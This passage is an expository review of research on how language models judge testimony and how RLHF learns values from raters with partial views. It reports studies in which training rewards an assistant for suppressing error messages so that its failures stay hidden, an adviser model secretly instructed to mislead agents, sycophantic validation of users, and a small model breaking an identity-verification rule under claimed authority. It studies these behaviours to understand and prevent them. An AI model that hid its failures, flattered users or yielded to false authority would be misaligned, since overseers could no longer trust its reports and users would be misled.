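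Crediting the spirit barely increased the forecaster's authority on spiritual causes, except for Sonnet in the village where spirits exist. There, the record's effect on spiritual causes was 14.4 points when the spirit was credited and 3.0 when the post was. Sonnet seems to have treated the record in that village as evidence of access to spirits, and so as relevant to other claims about them.

### Scientists and spiritual leaders

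Guan's other two experiments can be compared with human results. In the first, a physicist or a spiritual leader makes an impressive but empty statement, such as a call to explore the cosmos as "an interface between faith and empathy". People in 24 countries rated the credibility of such statements from 1 to 7. In the sample Guan used, the physicist averaged 4.34 and the spiritual leader 3.69.

Each of the six models did the task twice, once as itself and once in the role of the human participants. The models preferred the spiritual leader in ten of the 12 cases and had no clear preference in the other two. When Guan replaced the spiritual vocabulary with words like "entropy" and "decoherence", leaving the statements just as empty, the models favored the scientist in ten of the 12 cases. The models appear to have matched speakers to vocabulary, which is a crude way to judge the scope of expertise.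 With only two statements of each kind, it is hard to say how general this pattern is.

In the other experiment, a trusted expert shares a belief but admits that its mechanism is "unknown" or "a mystery". The table shows how far confidence in the belief then fell on a seven-point scale and gives the range across the models that played the human participants.

| | Religious belief, "unknown" | Religious belief, "a mystery" | Scientific belief, "unknown" | Scientific belief, "a mystery" |
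|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Models | 0.12 to 0.63 | −0.09 to 0.25 | 0.61 to 1.24 | 1.01 to 1.58 |

The models started with about the same confidence as the people they were imitating but responded differently to the expert. Mystery barely lowered the models' confidence in religious beliefs. Guan suggests this may be because religious writing often treats mystery as fitting or because developers train assistants to be respectful about faith, but the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

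### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared how four models responded to advice from friends, domain experts and other language models. They gave the models yes-or-no questions and added that one, three, five or nine advisers of one kind had all given a certain answer. A coin flip decided whether that answer was right, so the labels carried no information about accuracy. The prompt didn't mention the coin flip or give the advisers any motive to mislead.

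| Task | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other models. On reading comprehension, the four models were wrong 10% to 12% of the time without advice, and unanimous advice from nine other models raised that error rate by only about five percentage points.

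When an expert and another model disagreed, the tested models seldom changed their answers. When they did, they moved toward the expert 91% of the time on reading, 95% on reasoning and 81% on moral questions. When a friend replaced the expert, they moved toward the friend only 28% to 40% of the time.

This isn't obviously too much deference. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could measure the change in the odds on reading questions. Nine wrong experts shifted the odds toward their answer by a factor of about 2,900, nine other models by 40, and nine friends by 10. If the advisers were independent, those factors would be correct for experts who are right 71% of the time, models that are right 60% of the time and friends who are right 56% of the time. A reader who knew nothing else might well expect domain experts to be right more often than that. The experiment shows that the label matters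 a great deal, but it doesn't test how models treat experts speaking outside their field, because the prompt always placed the experts in the right domain.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that older models, including GPT-3.5 and members of the Llama 3 and Claude 3 families, said they trusted human experts more than specialized algorithms, but usually picked the algorithm when they had to choose one to rely on. This preference for the algorithm was weakest in predicting heart disease, where the models chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%.

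### The reliability of real outlets

In the largest of these experiments, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's ratio of pupils to teachers in 1984. They then told the model that a particular real news site gave another figure, and asked again. The figure was the true value or a third, half, twice or three times that value. The 132 news sites varied in popularity and in a reliability score that combines several published ratings.

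The outlet's reliability had little effect on how much the models changed their answers. When the researchers compared two outlets making the same claim on the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable one 51% to 52% of the time (chance is 50%). The correlation between reliability and the size of the change was about 0.03 overall, compared with 0.07 for popularity. Newer and larger models were better at changing their answers toward the truth but no better at telling sources apart.

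Ashkinaze and colleagues looked for the cause by having the models rate each outlet before answering again. The ratings correlated with the published scores at 0.41, so the models had some idea of which outlets were reliable. Their answers followed their own ratings fairly well (0.46) but the published scores only weakly (0.09). The models therefore misjudged some sources and didn't fully apply their own judgments.

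The reliability score measures how well an outlet reports news, so it is weak evidence about a school statistic from 1984. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that credibility can depend on the claim, and chose news sites because they cover many subjects. A careful reader who already knew roughly the right answer would also give little weight to a figure three times too high, whichever outlet printed it. Some of the models' indifference to reliability may therefore be sensible. Their greater sensitivity to popularity is harder to defend, though it was slight.

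### An adviser with a bonus

None of the sources so far had a reason to mislead. Psychologists use the term vigilance for a listener's efforts to avoid being misinformed, and they separate vigilance toward a speaker's competence from vigilance toward the speaker's motives. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how a rational listener should handle motives. Their example is someone who recommends a credit card and may receive a bonus if the listener signs up. The speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards:

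joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

A purely selfish speaker has λ = 0 and a purely altruistic one has λ = 1. Speakers tend to say whatever leads to the higher joint reward, and the listener infers from what they said whether the card is good.

In a simplified version, a good card is worth 1 to the listener, a bad card −1 and no card 0. The adviser can recommend the card or warn against it, and assumes the listener will obey. The chance of a recommendation is 1 / (1 + e^(−4 × joint reward)), where the 4 sets how consistently the adviser picks the better option. An acquaintance with λ = 0.5 and a bonus worth 1 gets a joint reward of 1 from recommending a good card and 0 from recommending a bad one, and so recommends 98% of good cards and 50% of bad ones.

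| Adviser | Value of the bonus | Recommends a good card | Recommends a bad card | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the card is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance (λ = 0.5) | 0 | 88% | 12% | 7.4 | 88% |
| Acquaintance | 1 | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | 66% |
| Acquaintance | 3 | 99.97% | 98% | 1.02 | 50% |
| Close friend (λ = 0.9) | 0 | 97% | 3% | 37 | 97% |
| Close friend | 1 | 98% | 4% | 25 | 96% |
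| Close friend | 3 | 99% | 8% | 12 | 92% |

The large bonus makes the acquaintance's recommendation worthless as evidence, though it may still be true. A warning from the same acquaintance would count about 54 to 1 against the card, because it would go against the acquaintance's financial interest. The friend's recommendation still counts as evidence despite the bonus, because the friend would rather lose the money than see the listener with a bad card.

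Oktar and colleagues asked 77 adults to rate a card that a stranger, neighbor, close friend or romantic partner had recommended for a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. As the model predicts, ratings fell as the bonus grew, but they fell less when people thought the adviser was more altruistic. When the adviser was a stranger, ratings could fall below the neutral point, as if people took a large bonus as a sign that the card was bad.

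### From vignettes to advertisements

Language models can do this too when the prompt states the incentives. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models recommendations like these about finance, real estate and medicine. Each prompt stated the adviser's relationship to the listener and the size of the reward. The researchers also asked each model how much it trusted the adviser and how attractive it considered the reward, then used the rational model to calculate how much the advice should have influenced each language model.

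The calculated and actual answers had a correlation of 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reasoning models did worse, with about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. Small models ranged from 0.29 to 0.61. All of these models are now old, so newer reasoning models may not have the same weakness.

The next test used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with brand and product names removed. The models had to infer how much the sponsorship was worth to the channel and how much the channel cared about its viewers. The correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Telling the models to consider the channel's "intentions and incentives" raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. Even with this reminder, in 10 of 12 comparisons the fit was better for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for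 the longest, so irrelevant detail may have distracted the models.

This gap probably overstates how much vigilance the models lost. The vignettes ranged from a partner with no bonus to a stranger with a large one, which makes a high correlation easy to get, while the advertisements all came from channels with a sponsor. If a model gave every channel similar ratings for trust and reward, the rational model would predict similar ratings for every product, and small differences between the products themselves could obscure the correlation. The test also measures only whether a model's ratings are consistent with each other, so a model that trusted every advertisement too much could still score well if its ratings rose and fell in the right pattern.

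In a simpler experiment, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate differences between numbers of colored dots. The model then received another player's advice or secretly saw that player's actual answer. The prompt stated the payoffs and said that advice need not be honest, but the model had to infer whether the other player would mislead it. Both models shifted their estimates more toward the secretly observed answer than toward the advice, as people do, and both were influenced more when the players' interests coincided.

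### Harmful advice during a task

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested how six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, respond to advice while browsing the web or editing code. In three tasks, the agent had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best deal among listings that included a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security flaw. A second model, which always knew the best solution, gave advice at each step and had hidden instructions either to help or to mislead. The agent was told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser, so it had to infer the adviser's motive.

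Without advice, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and harmful advice lowered it to about 31%. The models followed bad advice when they weren't asked to evaluate it, though they could often recognize it when asked. When the researchers had them rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, the average was −0.47 for harmful advice and 0.54 for helpful advice.

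The researchers tried two remedies. One was a sentence warning that the advice might be manipulative. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, keeps the advice away from the model that chooses. One query extracts the recommended action, a second estimates that action's value without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third picks an action independently. A formula then updates a trust score for the adviser and selects one of the two actions.

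| Remedy | Solved with harmful advice | Solved with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the harness largely keeps the benefits of good advice, but their averages don't support this. An agent that saw no advice would solve 71% in both columns, so helpful advice added 20 points and the harness kept about three of them.

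The harness starts the trust score at 0.5 and prefers the adviser's action only if the score exceeds the agent's own success rate, typically about 0.7. After one recommendation with a positive value v, the score is 0.5 + 0.25v², which is 0.57 at the average value for helpful advice and at most 0.75. The harness will therefore ignore most good advice in the shopping and coding tasks, which involve a single decision. That may still be a reasonable tradeoff when a mistake could install a virus. The exact percentages are uncertain because there are only 24 tasks in all.

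### Valid corrections and pressure from users

A user who disagrees with a model may be correcting it or pushing it into an error. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, point out that counting how often a model gives in can't distinguish good judgment from stubbornness. For each of seven models, they found questions it consistently got right and others it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then disputed the model's answers, using the same words to correct wrong answers as to challenge right ones.

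If H is the share of conversations in which the model gives in to a user who is right, and F the share in which it gives in to one who is wrong, then

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose one model gives in to 90% of users who are right and 30% of users who are wrong, and another gives in to 70% and 10%. Both have a d′ of 1.8, so they are equally good at telling right users from wrong ones. They differ only in bias, which is −0.38 for the first and 0.38 for the second because the first gives in more readily.

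| Models | Gave in to a wrong user | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% | 1.5–1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 53–81% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55–97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96–100% | Too close to the ceiling to estimate |

Five models gave in more often when the user cited a textbook they couldn't look up than when the user simply disagreed, and the citation made four models worse at telling valid corrections from wrong ones. More forceful wording had little effect, and the two GPT-6 models gave in less often to stronger statements. Instructing models to change an answer only on evidence that survives checking mostly made them less willing to change their answers. When the user claimed authority, the instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but also reduced how often it accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%.

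How readily a model gave up a right answer didn't predict whether it would take an action it wasn't allowed to take. In a second study, the models worked in customer support and could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Llama, which had abandoned nearly every right answer, never broke this rule in 960 conversations, and neither did four other models. The smallest Ministral broke it in 58 of 672 conversations, mostly after the user claimed authority. The models could rely on the system message, so they didn't have to judge the user themselves.

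The prompts never stated the user's motive, and the models could hardly have inferred it. Basta and colleagues call the incorrect challenges manipulation, but a sincere user with a bad memory could have sent the same messages. The study measures whether models' responses depend on who is right, but it doesn't show whether models can recognize an intention to deceive.

### An honest source who could not see

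An informant who wants to mislead and an honest one who saw nothing can be equally uninformative. The acquaintance with the large bonus recommends the card whether it is good or bad, and so might a devoted friend who has only seen the advertisement. Knowing the friend's motives doesn't reveal whether the friend has read the terms. If there is a one in five chance that they have, the earlier formula for a witness who may not have looked gives a ratio of about 1.4, rather than the 37 in the table.

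The experiments on motives don't test whether models notice that an adviser lacks knowledge. Oktar and colleagues' vignette says that the adviser has done a lot of research, and Robinson and colleagues' adviser always knows the best solution. Wu and colleagues leave vigilance toward competence to future work. A model could therefore correctly discount advice from paid strangers and still believe a well-meaning friend who doesn't know enough to give good advice.

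Dishonesty and ignorance also call for different remedies. Secretly seeing another player's answer removes the worry that the player is lying, but it wouldn't correct an honest mistake, because a witness who had a poor view would write the same thing in a private diary. The two also differ in how they affect trust in the source's later claims. The acquaintance's hidden bonus is a reason to doubt their next paid recommendation, but the friend's failure to read the terms is little reason to doubt their opinion of a card they have used for years.

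## What this means for learning values from partial or biased accounts

People who rate a model's answers may be honest and careful, but they see only the part of the model's work that reaches their screen. Developers use these ratings to teach models values, meaning what people want and what they consider right. Models also pick up values from their training text, whose writers had limited vantage points too.

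### How models learn values from text and ratings

A large body of text contains many judgments, in places such as advice columns and court reports. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting who would approve of what, and later training influences which of those judgments the finished assistant makes. The text gives a limited view when a writer condemns something without having seen all of it, or leaves out details that would change the reader's mind.

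Ratings usually enter through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers, or two records of what an assistant did, and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The usual assumption about the rater is

P(rater prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(x) − G(y))))

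where G(x) is the value of x to the rater, and β is how consistently the rater picks the better option. If x is worth 2 more than y and β = 1, the rater picks x 88% of the time. Training works backward from the choices to the values. Enough comparisons determine G up to a constant, but only if the rater saw everything that affects it.

### When hiding an error scores better than admitting it

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when the rater sees only part of what happened. A rating is then testimony from a witness with a limited vantage point, and standard training treats the witness as having seen everything. If each course of events s always produces the same observation O(s), such as a log file, training converges on

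G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The sum runs over every course of events s′ that the rater considers possible. B is the probability the rater gives s′ after seeing the observation, and G is the true value of s′. G_obs therefore measures how good the events look to the rater.

In one example, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs them. It can install CUDA normally or with an option that suppresses error messages. The rater sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, either the assistant stopped there or the CUDA installation failed with its error messages suppressed. Suppose the rater considers these equally likely and dislikes a hidden failure slightly more than an open one.

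| What happened after the drivers were in place | What the log shows | True value | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| The assistant stopped | One success | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | One success | −5 | −2 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome, but it scores 2 points higher than the failure that the assistant admits. With β = 1, the rater would prefer the hidden failure 88% of the time, while a rater who knew what had happened would prefer it 27% of the time. The rater's reasoning is sound, but the training procedure mistakenly treats an average over two possibilities as a judgment of one of them.

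If CUDA installs half the time, the normal command has an average value of 3.5 and the one that suppresses errors has an average of 3. But the rater gives them average scores of 3.5 and 4.5, so training favors suppressing errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the assistant gains by making the rater overestimate its work. Their definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

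A more suspicious rater would help here. With these values, the assistant no longer gains by suppressing errors once the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. But suspicion can also lead training to the wrong behavior. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure scores stopping at −4.4. Training then favors attempting the CUDA installation with normal logging, which averages −2.5 but shows the rater that the assistant hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They proved that when partial observations lead training to the wrong behavior in this setting, the result must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

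These values are invented, but similar failures have occurred in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved of it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled people with limited time or skill into overrating answers and computer programs.

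### What a model of the rater can repair

A training procedure given the rater's beliefs could treat the score of −2 as an average over two possibilities and try to work out the value of each. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters, giving the procedure their exact beliefs. Two of the four cases use the CUDA task. In the other two, the assistant installs Python and then an add-on, NumPy. The NumPy installation shows no message unless the assistant requests a long report, which the rater dislikes reading.

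| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief when the log stops early | Ordinary training chose | Training with the rater's beliefs chose | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Install normally |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install normally | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop | Install normally | Install normally |
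| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Request the long report | Install normally | Install normally |

Knowing the beliefs led to the best choice in three of four cases, while ordinary training never did. The researchers attribute the success in the second row to luck, because the feedback there didn't determine the values.

In the NumPy task, a quiet success and an early stop leave identical logs, yet the feedback can still separate their values. The value of stopping after Python equals

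value(Python, then a failed installation) − value(a failed installation alone) + value(doing nothing)

and each of those three outcomes leaves its own distinctive log. Suppose this works out to 1, and the rater, who thinks a quiet success is 90% likely, scores the ambiguous log at 5.5. A quiet success must then be worth 6, because 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5.

No such calculation exists for two of the outcomes in the CUDA task. The assistant chooses whether to suppress errors before it knows whether the installation will work, and a success leaves the same log either way. If the rater considers the two kinds of success equally likely, only the average of their values affects the score. The feedback is therefore the same if both are worth 11 as it is if a normal success is worth −89 and a success with errors suppressed is worth 111. If the true values were 11 and 11 but a learner settled on the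 second pair, it would suppress errors every time, and more ratings from the same vantage point could not correct it.

In general, two sets of values are indistinguishable if their difference D, apart from a constant, satisfies

Σ B(s′ | o) × D(s′) = 0 for every observation o

D must also be a sum of values for the individual steps, and this requirement rules out every alternative in the NumPy task.

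Showing raters some complete records would help, and Lang and colleagues suggest mixing ratings of complete records, which are expensive, with cheaper ratings of partial ones. Raters could also question the assistant about what it did, but they would need a way to tell whether its answers are true. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that no ambiguity remains, but someone would still have to estimate the beliefs of real raters.

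### What the evaluator noticed

Lang and Forré assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security flaw, rather than assigning probabilities to whole sequences of events, which people seldom do. The code's true value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator likes that feature. The evaluator's rating is the same sum over the features they believe the code has.

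Suppose an evaluator rates several pieces of code and notices no security flaws, although one piece has one. The ratings would be the same whether the evaluator loves or hates security flaws. Rating one more piece of code, with a flaw the evaluator does notice, can show which is true. If the evaluator gives 5 to code that seems merely valid and −3 to valid code with a visible flaw, the flaw is worth −8 to the evaluator. The learner can then apply that value to the flaw the evaluator missed.

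This depends on knowing which flaw the evaluator noticed. If a learner assumed the evaluator had noticed both flaws, it would treat the two pieces of code as having the same features but scores of 5 and −3. If the other ratings had established that validity is worth 5, the best compromise would put the flaw at −4, half its true penalty. The evaluator must also notice each kind of fault at least some of the time. A fault that evaluators never recognize doesn't affect their ratings, so it can't be learned from them, much as an error that every author shares can't be found by comparing texts in a corpus.

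Nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about, so Lang and Forré propose using a language model's activations instead. One model would process the full record, and an adapted version would represent what the evaluator understood. The adapted version might be the same model prompted to think "like a typical human evaluator", or an earlier training checkpoint that might have blind spots similar to the evaluator's. They didn't test any of this. The role-playing experiments described earlier suggest caution about the prompt, because many models revealed facts that their characters could not have known. The correction fails if the simulated evaluator detects a flaw that the real one missed.

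### Wanting noodles or not knowing the shop is closed

People's everyday choices are also evidence of what they value, but those choices depend on what they know. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and weaknesses together. The program models people as choosing each action with a probability proportional to e^(α × expected value), where the expected value depends on their beliefs and α depends on how consistently they choose. It also accounts for temptation by giving extra weight to rewards available soon.

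In one scene, a person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. The person may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or may have wanted to avoid a tempting donut store on the shorter route. A program that assumes everyone is fully informed rules out the first explanation.

Suppose half of all walkers prefer noodles and half prefer the cafe, and half of each group think the noodle shop is open. Noodle lovers who think it is open take the long route 90% of the time, and everyone else takes it 10% of the time. After seeing someone take the long route, a learner that allows for false beliefs estimates an 83% chance that the person prefers noodles. A learner that assumes everyone knows the shop is closed stays at 50%.

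Evans and colleagues compared their program with people. Participants who were asked to explain the routes in two scenes favored the same three explanations as the program. In another test, a person chose a donut store on two trips and a cafe on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that this person really preferred the cafe and had given in to temptation twice. Of 50 participants, 54% agreed, which the researchers describe as a majority. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is also compatible with an even split.

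The people in the scenes were fictional and had no true preferences to compare with the answers. The experiments therefore test whether the program reasons as people do, not whether either is right. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

### Opposite values that produce the same behavior

The program could separate preferences from mistakes because its designers had specified what kinds of mistake people make. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function R, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior π:

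p(R) = π

The learner observes only a person's behavior. If one account of what the person values and how they act on those values fits the behavior, then reversing both fits it equally well. Someone who orders soup every day may love soup and choose well, or hate soup and choose as badly as possible. A person who wants nothing and acts purely out of habit would also order soup.

Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes very little extra code, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. An explanation in which people want exactly what they do, and never make mistakes, is close to the shortest possible, because it adds almost nothing to the information that any explanation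 needs to reproduce the behavior.

They also argue that a realistic account of human values would be longer, because it would have to say how strongly each bias acts in each situation. This step is a conjecture, and the measured length depends on the programming language. The result about opposites still holds for any language in which reversing the signs is easy. More observation would not help, because the learner in their argument can already predict the person's behavior perfectly.

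Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning values is hopeless. People constantly judge that a friend has made a mistake, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One might be that people usually get what they want when the choice is easy and they know the facts. With enough such assumptions, loving soup becomes a much better explanation than hating soup and always failing to get what one wants.

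Text could help here because, unlike silent behavior, it contains a vast number of remarks in which people explain one another's mistakes, such as "she didn't know the shop had closed". A language model could plausibly learn from these how people tell a mistake from a preference. But that is conjecture, and the original argument still applies. Saying "I hate soup" is also behavior, and a reversed explanation can account for it, so a developer would still have to assume that people's remarks about values and mistakes are mostly right.

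*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person starts out choosing badly and improves with practice. The paper proves guarantees for several methods of inferring what such a person wants, and proves that no guarantee is possible in other cases. If mistakes fade with practice, a person's later choices are better evidence of their preferences than their early ones.

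### When raters know something the learner does not

The rater of the installation log knew less than the assistant, but raters sometimes know more. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's ratings but is missing from the data the reward model receives. It can include facts about the raters themselves.

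Suppose two answers recommend a painkiller, and the longer one warns against combining it with another drug. For the 80% of raters who don't take the other drug, the shorter answer is better by 1 point. For the remaining 20%, it is worse by 10 points. If each rater chooses the answer that is better for them, the shorter one wins 80% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher. Yet its average value across raters is 1.2 points lower, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. The comparisons record which answer each rater prefers but not how much better it is for them.

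Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range can indicate hidden context, and developers can then favor answers that few people would find very bad. In the painkiller example, that would probably mean keeping the warning.

The range doesn't show what the hidden context is, though. If the minority knows about a danger, the assistant should ask users which drugs they take, but if the minority simply likes longer answers, it only needs to ask how much detail users want. Raters could supply the missing information by giving their reasons.

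### Stories and their heroes

Stories offer more information than choices alone because they often describe what characters knew, what they intended and what happened as a result. Riedl and Harrison proposed in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* that an artificial agent could learn values by reading stories. Riedl's reason, quoted in Vice's *AI can learn values from reading*, was that there is no large collection of moral and immoral behavior to learn from, but there are stories in which people put "their values and beliefs on display".

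Innovation Toronto's article on the project describes how the Quixote system was meant to work. An earlier program, Scheherazade, collected plots from people on the internet and worked out the normal order of events. Quixote turned that order into rewards for a second program, which learned by trial and error. The second program earned rewards for acting like the protagonist of a story rather than randomly or like the antagonist. In a story about buying medicine, it might earn rewards for waiting in line and paying, but not for grabbing the box and running.

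Treating the protagonist as the one to imitate supplies one of the normative assumptions that behavior alone can't provide, but it also builds in the protagonist's vantage point. In a story about a son who lies to protect his family, the lie may look admirable because the story leaves out the side of the person he deceives. Combining many versions of a plot reduces the influence of any one teller, but not of a bias they all share. Choosing better narrators would also be hard to automate, given how poorly models did on the tests of unreliable narrators.

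Riedl and Harrison presented the general idea as a hypothesis. A program that learns the usual steps of an errand has learned a social convention, which is far from learning how to act when conventions conflict or when following one would hurt somebody.

### One side of a quarrel

People who ask for advice usually tell a story centered on themselves. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) measures how models respond. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. Across eight models, responses offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, much more often than human responses did.

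Validation can be kind and appropriate, so it isn't clear evidence of bad judgment. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a stricter measure that uses both sides of the same conflict. In one example, the user asks whether they were wrong to get angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. A model shows moral sycophancy if it clears this user and also clears the mother when she asks. According to the paper, this is the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because siding with both people requires inconsistent moral judgments.

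That reasoning is strongest when both versions contain the same facts. In real quarrels, each side tends to omit whatever makes it look bad. A model that fully believed each account could find both parties blameless while applying the same moral standard to each. Its mistake would then be failing to consider what the teller had left out, rather than tending to please the user.

Suppose 95% of people who are in the right tell a story that makes them look right, and 80% of people who are in the wrong do the same. Such a story raises an even chance that the teller is in the right to only 54%, because its likelihood ratio is about 1.2. A model should therefore usually respond that it needs the mother's side before deciding who was at fault.

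Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the model the same one-sided account but attributing it to a stranger whom the user has never met. If the model still judged the teller blameless, it would probably be taking the account at face value. If it did so only when the teller was the user, it would probably be accommodating the user. Yuan and colleagues' finding that models built on the narrator's suspicion more often in first-person accounts hints at accommodation, but the study was small.

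Human ratings may make the problem worse. *ELEPHANT* also examined human preference datasets that developers use for training and found that they implicitly reward socially sycophantic answers. A rater comparing two replies to a request for advice has read only the user's side, and the mother doesn't rate either reply. As with the installation log, the missing information favors the answer that looks best to someone who has seen only part of the situation.

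Measurements of this behavior may not transfer from one setting to another. The 2026 paper compares models in consumer apps with models accessed through an API, and according to its title, the two differ. A developer who tests only one could be misled about the other.

### Which steps carry over from facts to values

Many of the abilities that help a model weigh factual claims could also help it learn values from testimony, but there is much less evidence about values.

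| Step | Evidence with factual claims | Evidence with values |
|---|---|---|
| Represent what a speaker thinks | Probes and interventions | Probes and interventions for political leaning, which is much broader than a single value |
| Allow for what a speaker could not see | Experiments with stories, with mixed results | Proofs and small simulations with known beliefs |
| Learn from a source's record | Experiments with invented sources | Conjecture |
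| Discount copied claims | Experiments in which many models fail | Conjecture, and sometimes the wrong aim |

Other evidence can show that a newspaper often gets birth dates wrong, but there is no list of correct answers for checking moral claims. If training treated a source's agreement with other texts as evidence of its reliability, it would favor popular values over unpopular ones. For example, an early opponent of a cruel but widely accepted practice would look unreliable.

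Copying also matters differently for values than for facts. Ten newspapers that copy one witness's report count as one piece of evidence about what happened. If ten people adopt a moral view from the same teacher, all ten should count when the question is what people want, but their agreement may add little to the teacher's original argument that the view is right. A system that learns values has to distinguish what people want from what is right before it can decide how much weight to give repetition.

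### An error to correct or a perspective to keep

A deeper disagreement is about what to do with a partial view of a value. One side holds that a judgment based on incomplete information is a mistake. The rater who approved of the short installation log would change the score after learning about the hidden failure. Training on the original score doesn't respect the rater's values, because it rewards something the rater dislikes. Similarly, the noodle lover's preference is worth keeping, but not their belief about opening hours.

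A limited view can also be the source of what someone knows. A wheelchair user may object to a building entrance that everyone else finds convenient. Everyone else's view is limited too, and averaging the reports would discard the most informative one. Even people who agree on all the facts can want different things, as when a tenant wants quiet and a neighbor wants to practice the trumpet.

One way to tell an error from a difference in perspective is to show people what they missed and ask them again. If their judgment changes, it probably rested on an error, and if it doesn't, there is more reason to treat it as a perspective. This works well when what they missed is a log file. It works less well when the new experience changes the person, as nursing a dying parent might change someone's views on medical treatment. The earlier view isn't obviously a mistake, and the person can no longer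 return to it. Whoever selects the new information can also steer the answer, even if every item is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann give another reason to doubt that anyone can correct values neutrally. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and another study in which the order of questions changed how people judged their own values. How someone divides behavior into values and errors therefore also reflects their background. A developer who corrects raters' judgments has to choose whose idea of an error to use. Leaving the ratings alone isn't neutral either, because it would keep rewarding the assistant that hides its failures.

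Developers could avoid some of these choices by storing each judgment with the information behind it. They might note that one rater preferred the shorter painkiller answer and took no other drugs, and that another approved of an installation after reading only the log. A system could then keep the first judgment for users who also take no other drugs, and revise the second when the full record of the installation became available. Existing methods each provide part of this. Distributional preference learning preserves disagreement between raters but not its causes. Lang and Forré model what an evaluator believed, but they assume a single evaluator with fixed values. A combined method would still need a rule for disagreements that remain after all the raters have seen the same facts.
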